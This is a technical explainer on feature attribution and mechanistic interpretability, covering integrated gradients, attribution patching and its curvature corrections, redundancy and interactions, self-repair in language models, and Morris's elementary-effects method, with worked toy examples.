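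A large step can still go in the wrong direction. In the saturated example, raising x from 1 by any amount adds at most 0.007 to the output. A large step can also land on a point with the same output. For f(x) = x² at x = 2, replacing x with a baseline of −2 changes nothing, while increasing x by only 0.1 changes the output by 0.41. It is safer to try several step sizes in both directions and record the largest absolute change, because increases and decreases can cancel when signed changes are averaged.

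If many queries are practical, the analyst can plot the whole response curve, known as an individual conditional expectation curve. To do so, the analyst holds the other inputs at their present values, moves one input across its range and records the output at each point. For the applicant with an income of 60,000, an analyst could query the lender's model at incomes of 0, 5,000, 10,000 and so on up to 100,000. Those 21 queries would show a jump between 40,000 and 45,000, and six more, each halving the interval, would locate the threshold to within 100. The applicant's curve for age would be flat.

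A curve shows more than a single score does, including whether the input is at a peak, on a plateau or just short of a sharp drop. But a grid can miss a narrow spike between two of its points, and the analyst can rule out such a spike only by knowing how steep the function can get. The curve also describes one setting of the other inputs, and may look quite different at another. Computing curves for fifty inputs takes about a thousand queries per prediction. Curves are impractical for the pixels of an image, where a map of one number per pixel is also easier to read.

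### Integrated gradients: adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, the method from the two-input example of Sarpong and Commey, keeps the convenience of slopes but averages them along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the slope at x = 0 is 5, almost 150 times the slope at x = 1. Half of the rise in output occurs before x reaches 0.14. The path has to cross this steep part because f is continuous and must rise somewhere to get from 0 to 0.993. Adding up the slopes along the path gives 1 − exp(−5) = 0.993, the correct total.

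Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients by axioms, which are properties they think any attribution should have. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and have different outputs. They show that the slope at the input can break this rule with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the slope is zero, and so is the curvature, so a second-order correction would add nothing. On the path from the baseline of 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 to get a score of 1.

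Integrated gradients also satisfies completeness, a stronger property, which means that its scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values satisfy it too, and DeepLIFT is designed to. However, Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because its scores depend on how the network is built. Integrated gradients gives both networks the same scores because it uses only the function's slopes.

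In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over m points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 per cent of the correct one, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because the network was so nonlinear. Their formula takes the slope at the end of each step. In the saturated example, it gives 0.58 with 5 steps, 0.94 with 50 and 0.985 with 300. Too few steps miss much of the steep part, so the score is too low for the same reason as before. Taking the slope in the middle of each step would give 0.95 with 5 steps. By completeness, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′), so an analyst can check their sum and use more steps if it differs.

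For a single input, integrated gradients is a slow way to compute a difference that two queries would give exactly. It is more efficient with many inputs, because one backward pass gives the slopes of all of them at a point on the path. For an image of 10,000 pixels, Sundararajan and colleagues compare their 20 to 300 calls with the 10,000 that a Shapley calculation needs for just one ordering of the pixels.

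The method can also miss an important input, because completeness holds only if f is continuous, and the lender's rule is not. Along a path from an income of 0 to one of 60,000, the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so income scores zero although the output goes from 0 to 1. The completeness check would reveal this error, because the scores would add up to 0 instead of 1. Ensembles of decision trees have the same problem, since their outputs also change in jumps. Kinks in a continuous function do not cause it. Many networks have kinks because they use the ReLU function, max(0, z), and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, show that the scores of such networks coincide with those of smooth approximations to them.

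If the baseline and the input have the same output, the scores must add up to zero. For example, x² has the same output at x = 2 and at a baseline of −2, so x gets a score of zero. The check passes because the sum is correct.

Integrated gradients can also miss an input when the straight line from the baseline avoids the region where that input matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of f = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Everywhere on the line beyond the baseline, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so x₁ gets the whole score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. Shapley values would give each of them ½. They regard the choice between these results as somewhat subjective. But setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output to 0, so the model does use x₂ even though integrated gradients gives it a score of 0.

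It is harder to say how often flat regions mislead people in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues show images on which integrated gradients picks out more distinctive features than slopes do, but readers have to judge those maps by eye. They turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of could separate faults in the method from faults in the model or artefacts of the altered images. Researchers who study the inside of language models can check slopes more directly, by measuring the true effect of a change and comparing it with the slope's prediction.

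### The same error inside language models

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and neurons, which transform the information at one position. To find out which of these components produce a behaviour, researchers can treat a component's activation (the number or list of numbers it produces) as the input and the rest of the network as the function.

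In activation patching, researchers run the model on two matched prompts, store the activations from one run, and repeat the other run with a single component's activation replaced by the stored one. The component's effect is the resulting change in the output, such as the log-probability of the correct next word. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use prompts such as "City: Barcelona, Country: Spain" and "City: Beijing, Country: China". This is leave-one-out applied to a component instead of an input, with the baseline taken from the other prompt. It needs a separate run of the model, or forward pass, for every component. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a large language model.

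Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from slopes. If M is the output as a function of the activation a, and δ is the difference between the two stored activations, the estimate is

∇M(a)·δ

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass to cover all components. It is the slope term of the Taylor expansion, so it can fail in all the ways that the slope fails for x² and 1 − exp(−5x).

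Kramár and colleagues paid particular attention to false negatives and found two kinds. Researchers normally patch the highest-ranked components afterwards to confirm them, so they soon discover if a component was ranked too high, but they miss one ranked too low unless they patch every component.

The first kind of error comes from saturation. An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from other positions and converts the results into weights between 0 and 1. When a weight is already close to 1, a small change in the query or key hardly alters it, so the slope is nearly zero even if the full patch would lower the weight. When Kramár and colleagues plotted true ranks against estimated ones for Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, many of the badly underrated components were queries and keys whose patches changed the attention weights a great deal.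 To correct this, they compute the new attention weights exactly and use slopes only for the steps that follow. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The second kind comes from cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small relative error in one of them can make the estimated total many times too small. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation once for each layer, blocking the slopes that pass through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Of the three worst neuron misses that this repaired, two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so this type of cancellation cannot have hidden it. The repair matters less when researchers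 average over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to be specific to a single prompt.

### Predicting the error from the curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, set out to predict the size of the error for any component. They apply the Taylor expansion to M, so the error of attribution patching is

½δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the Hessian of the output with respect to the patched activation. It covers everything that happens to the activation on its way to the output. A natural shortcut for a neuron would be to use only the curvature of its own activation function. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times as large, with almost no correlation between the two. Correcting the estimates with the local curvature produced errors of more than 750 per cent.

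They conclude that most of the error comes from the network downstream rather than the patched component. This must be right for attention heads, since they patch the head's output, after the attention weights are applied. For neurons the conclusion seems too strong, because the shortcut they tested leaves out how strongly the output depends on the neuron's value, which any correction would need as a multiplier. Their results also suggest that the activation function matters. In Pythia-410M, the median error of attribution patching was 35 per cent when they patched neurons just before the activation function and about 4 per cent just after it. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen to patch after it because the response is closer to linear there.

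The curvature term gives Zhang and Wang a warning signal, the reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|∇M·δ|)

R is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the slope term. In the saturated example, R is 0.25 for the 10 per cent cut and 2.5 for the move to zero. The second value correctly indicates that the slope estimate is unreliable, but it understates the error, which is 28 times the estimate. For x² at zero, the slope term is zero, and Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite, which flags the component.

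On 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, the score was only moderately good at finding estimates that were off by more than 50 per cent. Its AUC was 0.70, meaning that a randomly chosen bad estimate scored higher than a randomly chosen good one 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40 per cent of all components, and nearly two thirds of those flags were false alarms. Zhang and Wang report that the same threshold flagged only 7 per cent of components in a separate analysis of the same model, so it is uncertain how much work acting on the flags would take.

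The score did much better once they excluded either the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the quarter with the smallest true effects, with an AUC above 0.97 in every model they tested. A researcher knows the size of each patch in advance, but not the true effects. Dividing by the estimate also makes R unstable when the estimate is close to zero, which is where a false negative would be. Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute size of the possible error then.

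### Correcting the estimate, and what it costs

The correction adds the missing term, making the new estimate ∇M·δ + ½δᵀHδ. H is too large to write out for a large network, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, which can be computed by taking the dot product of the gradient and δ, then differentiating the result. On Pythia-410M, the correction increased the time per prompt from 0.8 to 2.2 seconds.

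Zhang and Wang illustrate this with GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) detects repeated words and was already known to contribute to the task. Activation patching gave it an effect of 0.765, the seventh largest. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have discarded it. Its reliability score was 1.32, far above the threshold. The correction raised its rank to 12th, high enough to keep it, but the corrected estimate of 0.404 was still little more than half the true effect.

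The results vary widely across models. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Correction in five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
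| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Pythia-410M, factual completion | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error, from 22.34 to 47.48 per cent. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches were too large for the expansion to hold. A correction also worsens the estimate for the saturated function in reverse, from x = 0 to x = 1. The slope gives a predicted rise of 5, while the true rise is 0.993. The curvature term subtracts 12.5, so the corrected prediction is a fall of 7.5, which is even further off and has the wrong sign.

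Their remedy is to divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one, which reduces the bound on the error in proportion to K². In the toy example, the predicted rise is 0.79 with five steps. In Pythia-410M, five steps reduced the error to 18.03 per cent, slightly less than with no correction.

The errors on the factual tasks are more worrying. Here integrated gradients moves each head separately from its original activation to the patched one, so with enough steps it should reproduce the true effect exactly. With ten steps, it still left errors of 32 to 64 per cent on the three factual tasks where Zhang and Wang ran it, and the five-step correction left almost the same errors. Perhaps both methods step over the same sharp bend. If not, something besides curvature makes the estimates differ from the measurements.

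Zhang and Wang report that one correction reduced the median relative error for attention heads by 72 to 90 per cent. In Pythia-410M it fell from 4.1 to 1.1 per cent, so the estimate for a typical head was close even before the correction. The large errors are among the few heads that matter most to a ranking, and the median does not reflect them. Over all 144 heads of GPT-2, the correction left the agreement between the estimated and true rankings practically unchanged. It helped near the cut-off, where the estimates recovered 100 per cent of the true top 20, up from 95 per cent.

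Zhang and Wang also compared their method with the fixes of Kramár and colleagues on Pythia-410M. The median error for heads was 4.4 per cent with plain attribution patching, 2.9 per cent with the earlier fixes and 1.0 per cent with the curvature correction. This result needs some caution because Zhang and Wang had to program the earlier method from its published description, and their summary of the step that addresses cancellation does not match the original, which blocks one layer at a time.

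Whether the correction is worth computing depends on how many components share a calculation. Zhang and Wang stress that computing integrated gradients for each head separately would take about 25 days of processor time per task on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 hours for one correction. But measuring a single head exactly takes only one forward pass, so any method that needs several passes for each head is slower than exact measurement. The single correction avoids this problem because one calculation covers all the components, and the researcher reads off one coordinate for each. However, each coordinate also includes the mixed second derivatives between that component and the others, which are not part of its isolated effect.

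Researchers can also save time by correcting only the flagged components. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the improvement with 28 per cent of the computation. In Pythia-410M, correcting the 7 per cent of components flagged at a threshold of 0.3 lowered the median error by only 10 per cent.

### A few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, measure the error on a sample instead of predicting it from curvature. They noticed that the errors for a single prompt tend to have the same sign, so they patch a small random sample of neurons, drawn evenly from eight bands of the ranking, and add the median error to every estimate they have not checked. They use the rest of their budget of 256 measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates.

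On Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with spending the same time only on the largest estimates. It also had lower errors than the curvature correction and integrated gradients on a smaller set of prompts, at the settings Zhang and colleagues tried. The sample had to include the lower part of the ranking. When they instead estimated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the result was worse than applying no shift in eight of nine settings.

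However, a lower average error does not necessarily mean fewer false negatives. Adding the same number to every unchecked estimate preserves their order from most negative to most positive, so it cannot identify a neuron whose effect attribution patching badly underestimates, such as L4H11.

A second version of the method learns a separate correction for each attention head from earlier prompts on the same task. On factual completion, it reduced the error in the heads' average effects by 75 to 79 per cent in two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52 per cent. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, since they had measured a head only on prompts where its estimate was large. On factual completion, the measurements covered only 13 to 18 per cent of the heads, and the others kept their original estimates. A head whose estimate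 always ranked near the bottom would never have been measured. The corrections were not shown to help find the heads with the largest average effects.

Kramár and colleagues proposed a test for large effects among the low-ranked components. A researcher sets aside the top components, say the first 1,024, and patches random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, the researcher compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that do not. A standard statistical test then uses the difference to set an upper limit on any missed effect, at a confidence level of 90, 99 or 99.9 per cent. In one of their trials, the limit fell to the size of the largest real miss fairly early. In another, which had no large miss, it kept falling as they collected more samples. The test relies on the effect of patching a subset being roughly the sum of its members' effects,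 so it can go wrong when components compensate for one another.

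## Redundancy and interaction: when changing one input at a time shows nothing

Sometimes no change to a single input moves the prediction, however large the change, even though the model uses that input. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that computes

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

When a = b = 1, the output min(1, a + b) is 1. Setting only one input to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives each input a score of zero, although together they account for the entire output. The slope with respect to each input is also zero, because the output is flat wherever a + b exceeds 1.

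The remedies for curvature don't work here. With b at 1, the output is 1 for every value of a between 0 and 1, so a's response curve is flat over its whole range. The inputs are redundant because either one alone is enough to produce the output.

### Sharing the credit

DeepLIFT handles this network by comparing each unit's value with its value at the baseline input, here (0, 0). The network first computes h = max(0, 1 − a − b) and then outputs 1 − h. Between the baseline and (1, 1), 1 − a − b falls from 1 to −1, and a and b each cause half of that fall. As a result, h falls from 1 to 0 and the output rises by 1. DeepLIFT's basic rule, Rescale, divides the change in h in the same proportions, so each input gets a score of ½.

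Shapley values give the same answer. Whichever input is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each scores ½. An input that the model ignored would score 0 under both methods, whereas leave-one-out would give 0 to that input and also to a and b.

For min(x₁, x₂), integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both give all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a rule called RevealCancel, which separates positive influences on a unit from negative ones and averages each group's effect with and without the other. It gives each input half of the minimum, as Shapley values do.

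They tested the rules on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. One of the network's tasks was to recognise sequences containing two short patterns, the binding sites of the proteins GATA1 and TAL1. In sequences that contained both patterns, gradient × input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally gave a strong TAL1 match a score of zero or less, but RevealCancel never did. On handwritten digits, however, integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient × input, which suggests saturation is less common there.

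### OR, AND and XOR

When a and b can only be 0 or 1, min(1, a + b) is the logical function OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and XOR only if exactly one is. The table gives each input's score for the prediction at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The two inputs always get the same score because they are interchangeable.

| | OR | AND | XOR |
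|---|---|---|---|
| f(0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| f(1, 0) and f(0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f(1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out at (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Switching on from (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Second difference | −1 | 1 | −2 |

Leave-one-out gives both inputs of OR a score of zero, and switching on one input at a time does the same for AND. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of these two scores, so both inputs get a nonzero value for OR and AND. For XOR, the two scores are −1 and 1, so both Shapley values are zero, even though removing either input flips the output.

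Zero is the exact Shapley value, so taking more samples would not fix this. XOR has the same output at (1, 1) as at the baseline, so any scores that satisfy completeness must add up to zero. If the method also treats interchangeable inputs alike, each score must be zero. An analyst can avoid the cancellation by averaging the absolute changes, which gives each input ½ for OR, ½ for AND and 1 for XOR, but then the scores no longer add up to the change in the prediction.

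The second difference is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

The second difference measures how much the effect of a changes when b goes from 0 to 1, and it is zero if the two effects add. In OR, a makes no difference when b is 1, so its effect falls from 1 to 0. In AND, a has an effect only when b is 1, so its effect rises from 0 to 1. In XOR, b reverses a's effect from 1 to −1. The second difference is nonzero for all three functions, and computing it takes only four queries.

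### Interactions among many inputs

If a changes by a small step h and b by a small step k, the second difference divided by hk estimates ∂²f/∂a∂b, a mixed second derivative from the Hessian. In the earlier example, 3a + b + 2bc, this derivative is 2 for b and c and 0 for the other pairs. But it can be zero at a point even when the inputs interact, as it is for min(1, a + b) at (1, 1), just as a slope can be zero even when an input has an effect.

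With more than two inputs, the second difference for a pair also depends on which other inputs are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over them:

Iᵢⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!] × [v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)]

Here S runs over every set of inputs that contains neither i nor j, and v(S) is again the output when only the inputs in S keep their values. With two inputs, the index is the second difference.

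The terms in this average can also cancel. Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1. If the third input is absent, the output is 1 only when both of the others are present, so their second difference is 1. If the third is present, either of the others is enough, and the second difference is −1. The index for every pair is therefore 0, although the model contains only interactions. Removing any one input at (1, 1, 1) has no effect, and neither does switching on any one from the baseline. The Shapley values of the single inputs, however, are ⅓ each.

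Integrated Hessians extend integrated gradients to pairs. An integrated-gradients score is itself a function of the inputs, so an analyst can apply integrated gradients to it a second time. For two different inputs, the result is

Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

Each input also has its own term, which adds to its interactions to give its integrated-gradients score. For example, a + b − 2ab is a smooth function that matches XOR when the inputs are 0 or 1. Its mixed derivative is −2 everywhere, and the average of αβ is ¼, so the interaction is −½. Integrated gradients gives each input a score of 0, so each input's own term must be +½. The decomposition shows that each score of 0 is the sum of two opposing effects.

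In a network made of ReLU units, second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, where they do not exist. The formula therefore gives zero interaction between a and b in min(1, a + b), even along a path that crosses the kink. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth approximation fixes this, but the function being analysed is then slightly different from the original.

Apart from the derivatives, these scores use only the model's outputs at mixtures of the input and the baseline, and sometimes those outputs are all the same. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ > 1 and 0 otherwise, and ignores x₃. With an input of (1, 1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0, 0), x₁ − x₂ can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the model outputs 0 for all eight mixtures. Every score is therefore zero,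 and the scores don't distinguish the two inputs the model uses from the one it ignores.

Their method also perturbs other cases that have a similar value for the input being tested. Suppose one of them has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. Its output is 1, and setting x₁ to 0 changes the output to 0, so x₁ can get a positive score. No case gives x₃ a positive score. However, the result no longer concerns only the original prediction. The positive score shows that the model uses x₁, while the zero score correctly showed that none of the eight mixtures would have changed the original prediction.

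### Removing every copy at once

Suppose k inputs carry the same information and the model outputs their maximum. If all of them equal 1, the output stays at 1 until all k are removed, so any test that leaves at least one in place gives the removed inputs zero importance.

An analyst who knows which inputs belong together can remove them in a single query. Otherwise, the analyst has to search through combinations, and 20 inputs form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 sets of four. If three of the 20 are redundant copies, removing one or two of them doesn't change the prediction, and the analyst may have to try all 1,140 triples to find them. Some searches need fewer queries, but they rely on assumptions about which interactions are likely. Removing all 20 inputs at once would show that some of them matter, but not which ones.

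Shapley values avoid the zeros here but give each of the k copies only 1/k of the credit. Take a model that adds the maximum of ten copies to 0.2 times a separate input y, with all the inputs at 1. Each copy scores 0.1 and y scores 0.2, so y ranks first. Removing y lowers the output by only 0.2, while removing all ten copies lowers it by 1, so a reader who kept only the top-ranked input would discard most of what determines the prediction.

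### A zebra without its head

Gu and Tresp looked for redundancy in then state-of-the-art image classifiers. They edited a photograph of two zebras to make three versions, one with a zebra's head removed and two with part of a body removed. The table gives the probability that each of five networks assigned to "zebra".

| Network | Original | Head removed | Part of body removed | Another part removed |
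|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| VGG16 | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| Inception_V3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| ResNet | 0.9985 | 0.9987 | 0.9975 | 0.9987 |
| DenseNet | 0.9805 | 0.9711 | 0.9900 | 0.9873 |

The largest drop was less than one percentage point, and four of the changes were slight increases. The remaining stripes were enough for the classifiers, so prediction difference analysis would give almost no importance to a zebra's head. Filling the gaps with noise led to the same conclusion.

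Part of this flatness comes from the probability scale. VGG16's fall from 0.9999 to 0.9995 looks tiny but cuts the odds by a factor of about five. The scale doesn't explain all of the flatness, though, because some networks' raw class scores also barely changed.

Gu and Tresp illustrate the failure with max(1, 1, 0), where removing any one input leaves the output at 1. They fix this with contextual prediction difference analysis, the method described earlier that tests each input alone. The first two inputs each give the full output of 1. The third gives 0, and the method splits the missing 1 equally between the other two inputs. The scores are therefore 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the same as the Shapley values.

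Gu and Tresp acknowledge that the resulting ranking is the same as ranking each input by the output it produces alone. The method therefore misses inputs that affect the output only in combination, just as switching on one input at a time does.

On VGG16, the new method took about 43 seconds per image, compared with 87 minutes for the original analysis. To compare accuracy, Gu and Tresp covered the highest-scoring position in each of 1,000 images with a 9 × 9 patch and measured the fall in the log-odds of the class. The new method caused larger falls than LIME or the original analysis. This is modest evidence, because the test removes one small patch at a time, a procedure that their zebra images show to be unreliable. The test also doesn't check whether low-scoring patches matter. The method needs a classifier that can recognise an object from an enlarged fragment, and Gu and Tresp consider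 it unsuitable for networks trained on handwritten digits.

### Language models that compensate for a missing part

The redundancy in the zebra photograph is visible, but inside a language model, researchers find it by removing a component and measuring how later components respond. Each layer adds its output to a running total, which the model uses to compute the logits of possible next words. Researchers can therefore calculate a component's direct effect, which is how much its own output contributes to a word's logit. They can also remove the component, let the later ones recompute, and measure the total change in that logit.

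McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing a layer often did much less damage than the loss of its direct effect would cause. If later layers had depended on the missing one, the damage should have been at least that large. They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge, and removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they called the Hydra effect.

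McGrath and colleagues also found that some late layers of neurons normally lower the logit of the most likely word, and lower it less when an earlier layer no longer promotes that word. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. A score based on removing such a layer would capture only about 30 per cent of its contribution. They warn against inferring that a component is unimportant because removing it has little effect, and suggest that more important components may be better protected.

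Removing a whole layer is drastic, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and measured the effect on text from the general training data. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The models partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied greatly from one word to the next. In some cases the later components overcompensated, and the model did better without the head.

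Possibly 30 per cent of the repair came from a step that involves no backup at all. Before computing the logits, the model divides the running total by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

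Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the divisor shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so the 2 per cent rescaling hides more than half of the head's direct effect.

### Backups or counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that when removing one component makes a second seem to compensate, the second was already active in the intact model and opposing the first. Removing the first also removes what the second was opposing, so the second appears to help. On this account, the term "self-repair" is misleading because it suggests a spare component that switches on when another fails.

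Suppose one component adds c to the output and a later one cancels 0.7c of that, leaving 0.3c. Removing the first lowers the output by only 0.3c, because the later component then has nothing to cancel. Removing only the later one raises the output by 0.7c, whereas removing an idle backup would change nothing. Here the first component's small score correctly measures its total effect, and no hidden copy exists.

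To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two neurons that carried 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons' values in steps, from those on a true statement to those on the matching false one or the reverse, and measured how much later components contributed at each step. A backup that switched on at a threshold would produce a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. Dividing by the size of the total explained at most 4.5 per cent of the responses they checked, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's work.

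This is good evidence against a sharp switch, at least within the neurons' normal range. Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit equally well, and that the response levels off outside that range. They also chose the 81 components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights among other components could be quite different.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides independent support. Its main measurements compared the directions in which successive layers change the running total, without removing anything. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would mean exactly opposite directions, and 0 unrelated ones). Doubling a layer's contribution made the next layer oppose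 it more strongly. When the contribution was deleted, the next layer sometimes wrote in the direction of the missing contribution instead. But the pattern did not appear in the other two families, which included GPT-2, where backups are best documented.

### Looking for backups after removing the main components

Those backups belong to the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences about Mary and John. Three attention heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each one separately.

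Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to identify from measurements of single components in the intact model. While the main heads work, the backup can have the same activation, slope and removal effect as a component the model never uses, so better estimates of those quantities would not distinguish the two.

An analyst can therefore measure the effect of removing each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the candidates by how much the effect grows. If the analyst has removed one main head, this change is the second difference with its sign reversed. If the analyst has removed several, the change combines all of the candidate's interactions with them, including those that involve three or more heads. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 evaluations, whereas the model has 487,344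 possible triples of heads.

The ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUC of 0.94. Removing single heads from the intact model gave 0.60, not much better than guessing. The best of the other intact-model scores, which used Kramár and colleagues' correction for cancellation, reached 0.67. These results fit dormant backups better than counterweights, since removing a strong counterweight alone should have a noticeable effect. They aren't decisive, because a counterweight that also makes a positive contribution could have a net effect near zero. In a study of the same circuit, Ahmad and colleagues could reach ten heads with their intervention and classed seven of them as counterweights.

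Gong and colleagues' method works only if the researcher already knows which components to remove first. When the team removed other sets of three heads, chosen to be at similar depths and to cause similar damage when removed, the AUC fell to 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. A head may therefore be a backup for the right set even if it still scores near zero after a researcher removes the wrong one.

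## Scores averaged over the input space

Changing an input may have no effect at one starting point and a large effect at another. Global methods therefore repeat the measurement at many points and average the results. The average can still be near zero for an input the model uses, either because effects of opposite sign cancel or because the input matters in only a few cases.

### Morris's elementary effects

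Max Morris published one of the simplest of these methods in 1991, to find the inputs without influence in simulations that are slow to run. It has five steps:

1. Rescale every input to run from 0 to 1, allow it a few equally spaced levels, and choose a step Δ that leads from one level to another.
2. Pick a random starting point on this grid and query the model.
3. Change one input by Δ, query again, and divide the change in the output by Δ. The result is an elementary effect.
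4. Leave that input at its new value and change the next one, until every input has moved once.
5. Repeat from other random starting points.

This gives a list of elementary effects for each input, which Morris summarised by its mean and standard deviation.

The mean can fail badly on the Ishigami function, which *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes as a common benchmark for sensitivity studies:

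f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = sin x₁ + 7 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

The three inputs vary independently and uniformly between −π and π. Suppose an analyst uses the four levels −π, −π/3, π/3 and π, with a step of two thirds of the range. The term 7 sin² x₂ equals 0, 5.25, 5.25 and 0 at these levels. Moving x₂ from −π to π/3 raises the output by 5.25, and moving it from −π/3 to π lowers the output by 5.25. The elementary effects of x₂ are therefore +7.9 and −7.9 equally often, and their mean is zero. Averages over the whole grid come to:

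| Input | Mean | Mean of absolute values | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 7.7 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| x₃ | 0 | 6.2 | 8.8 |

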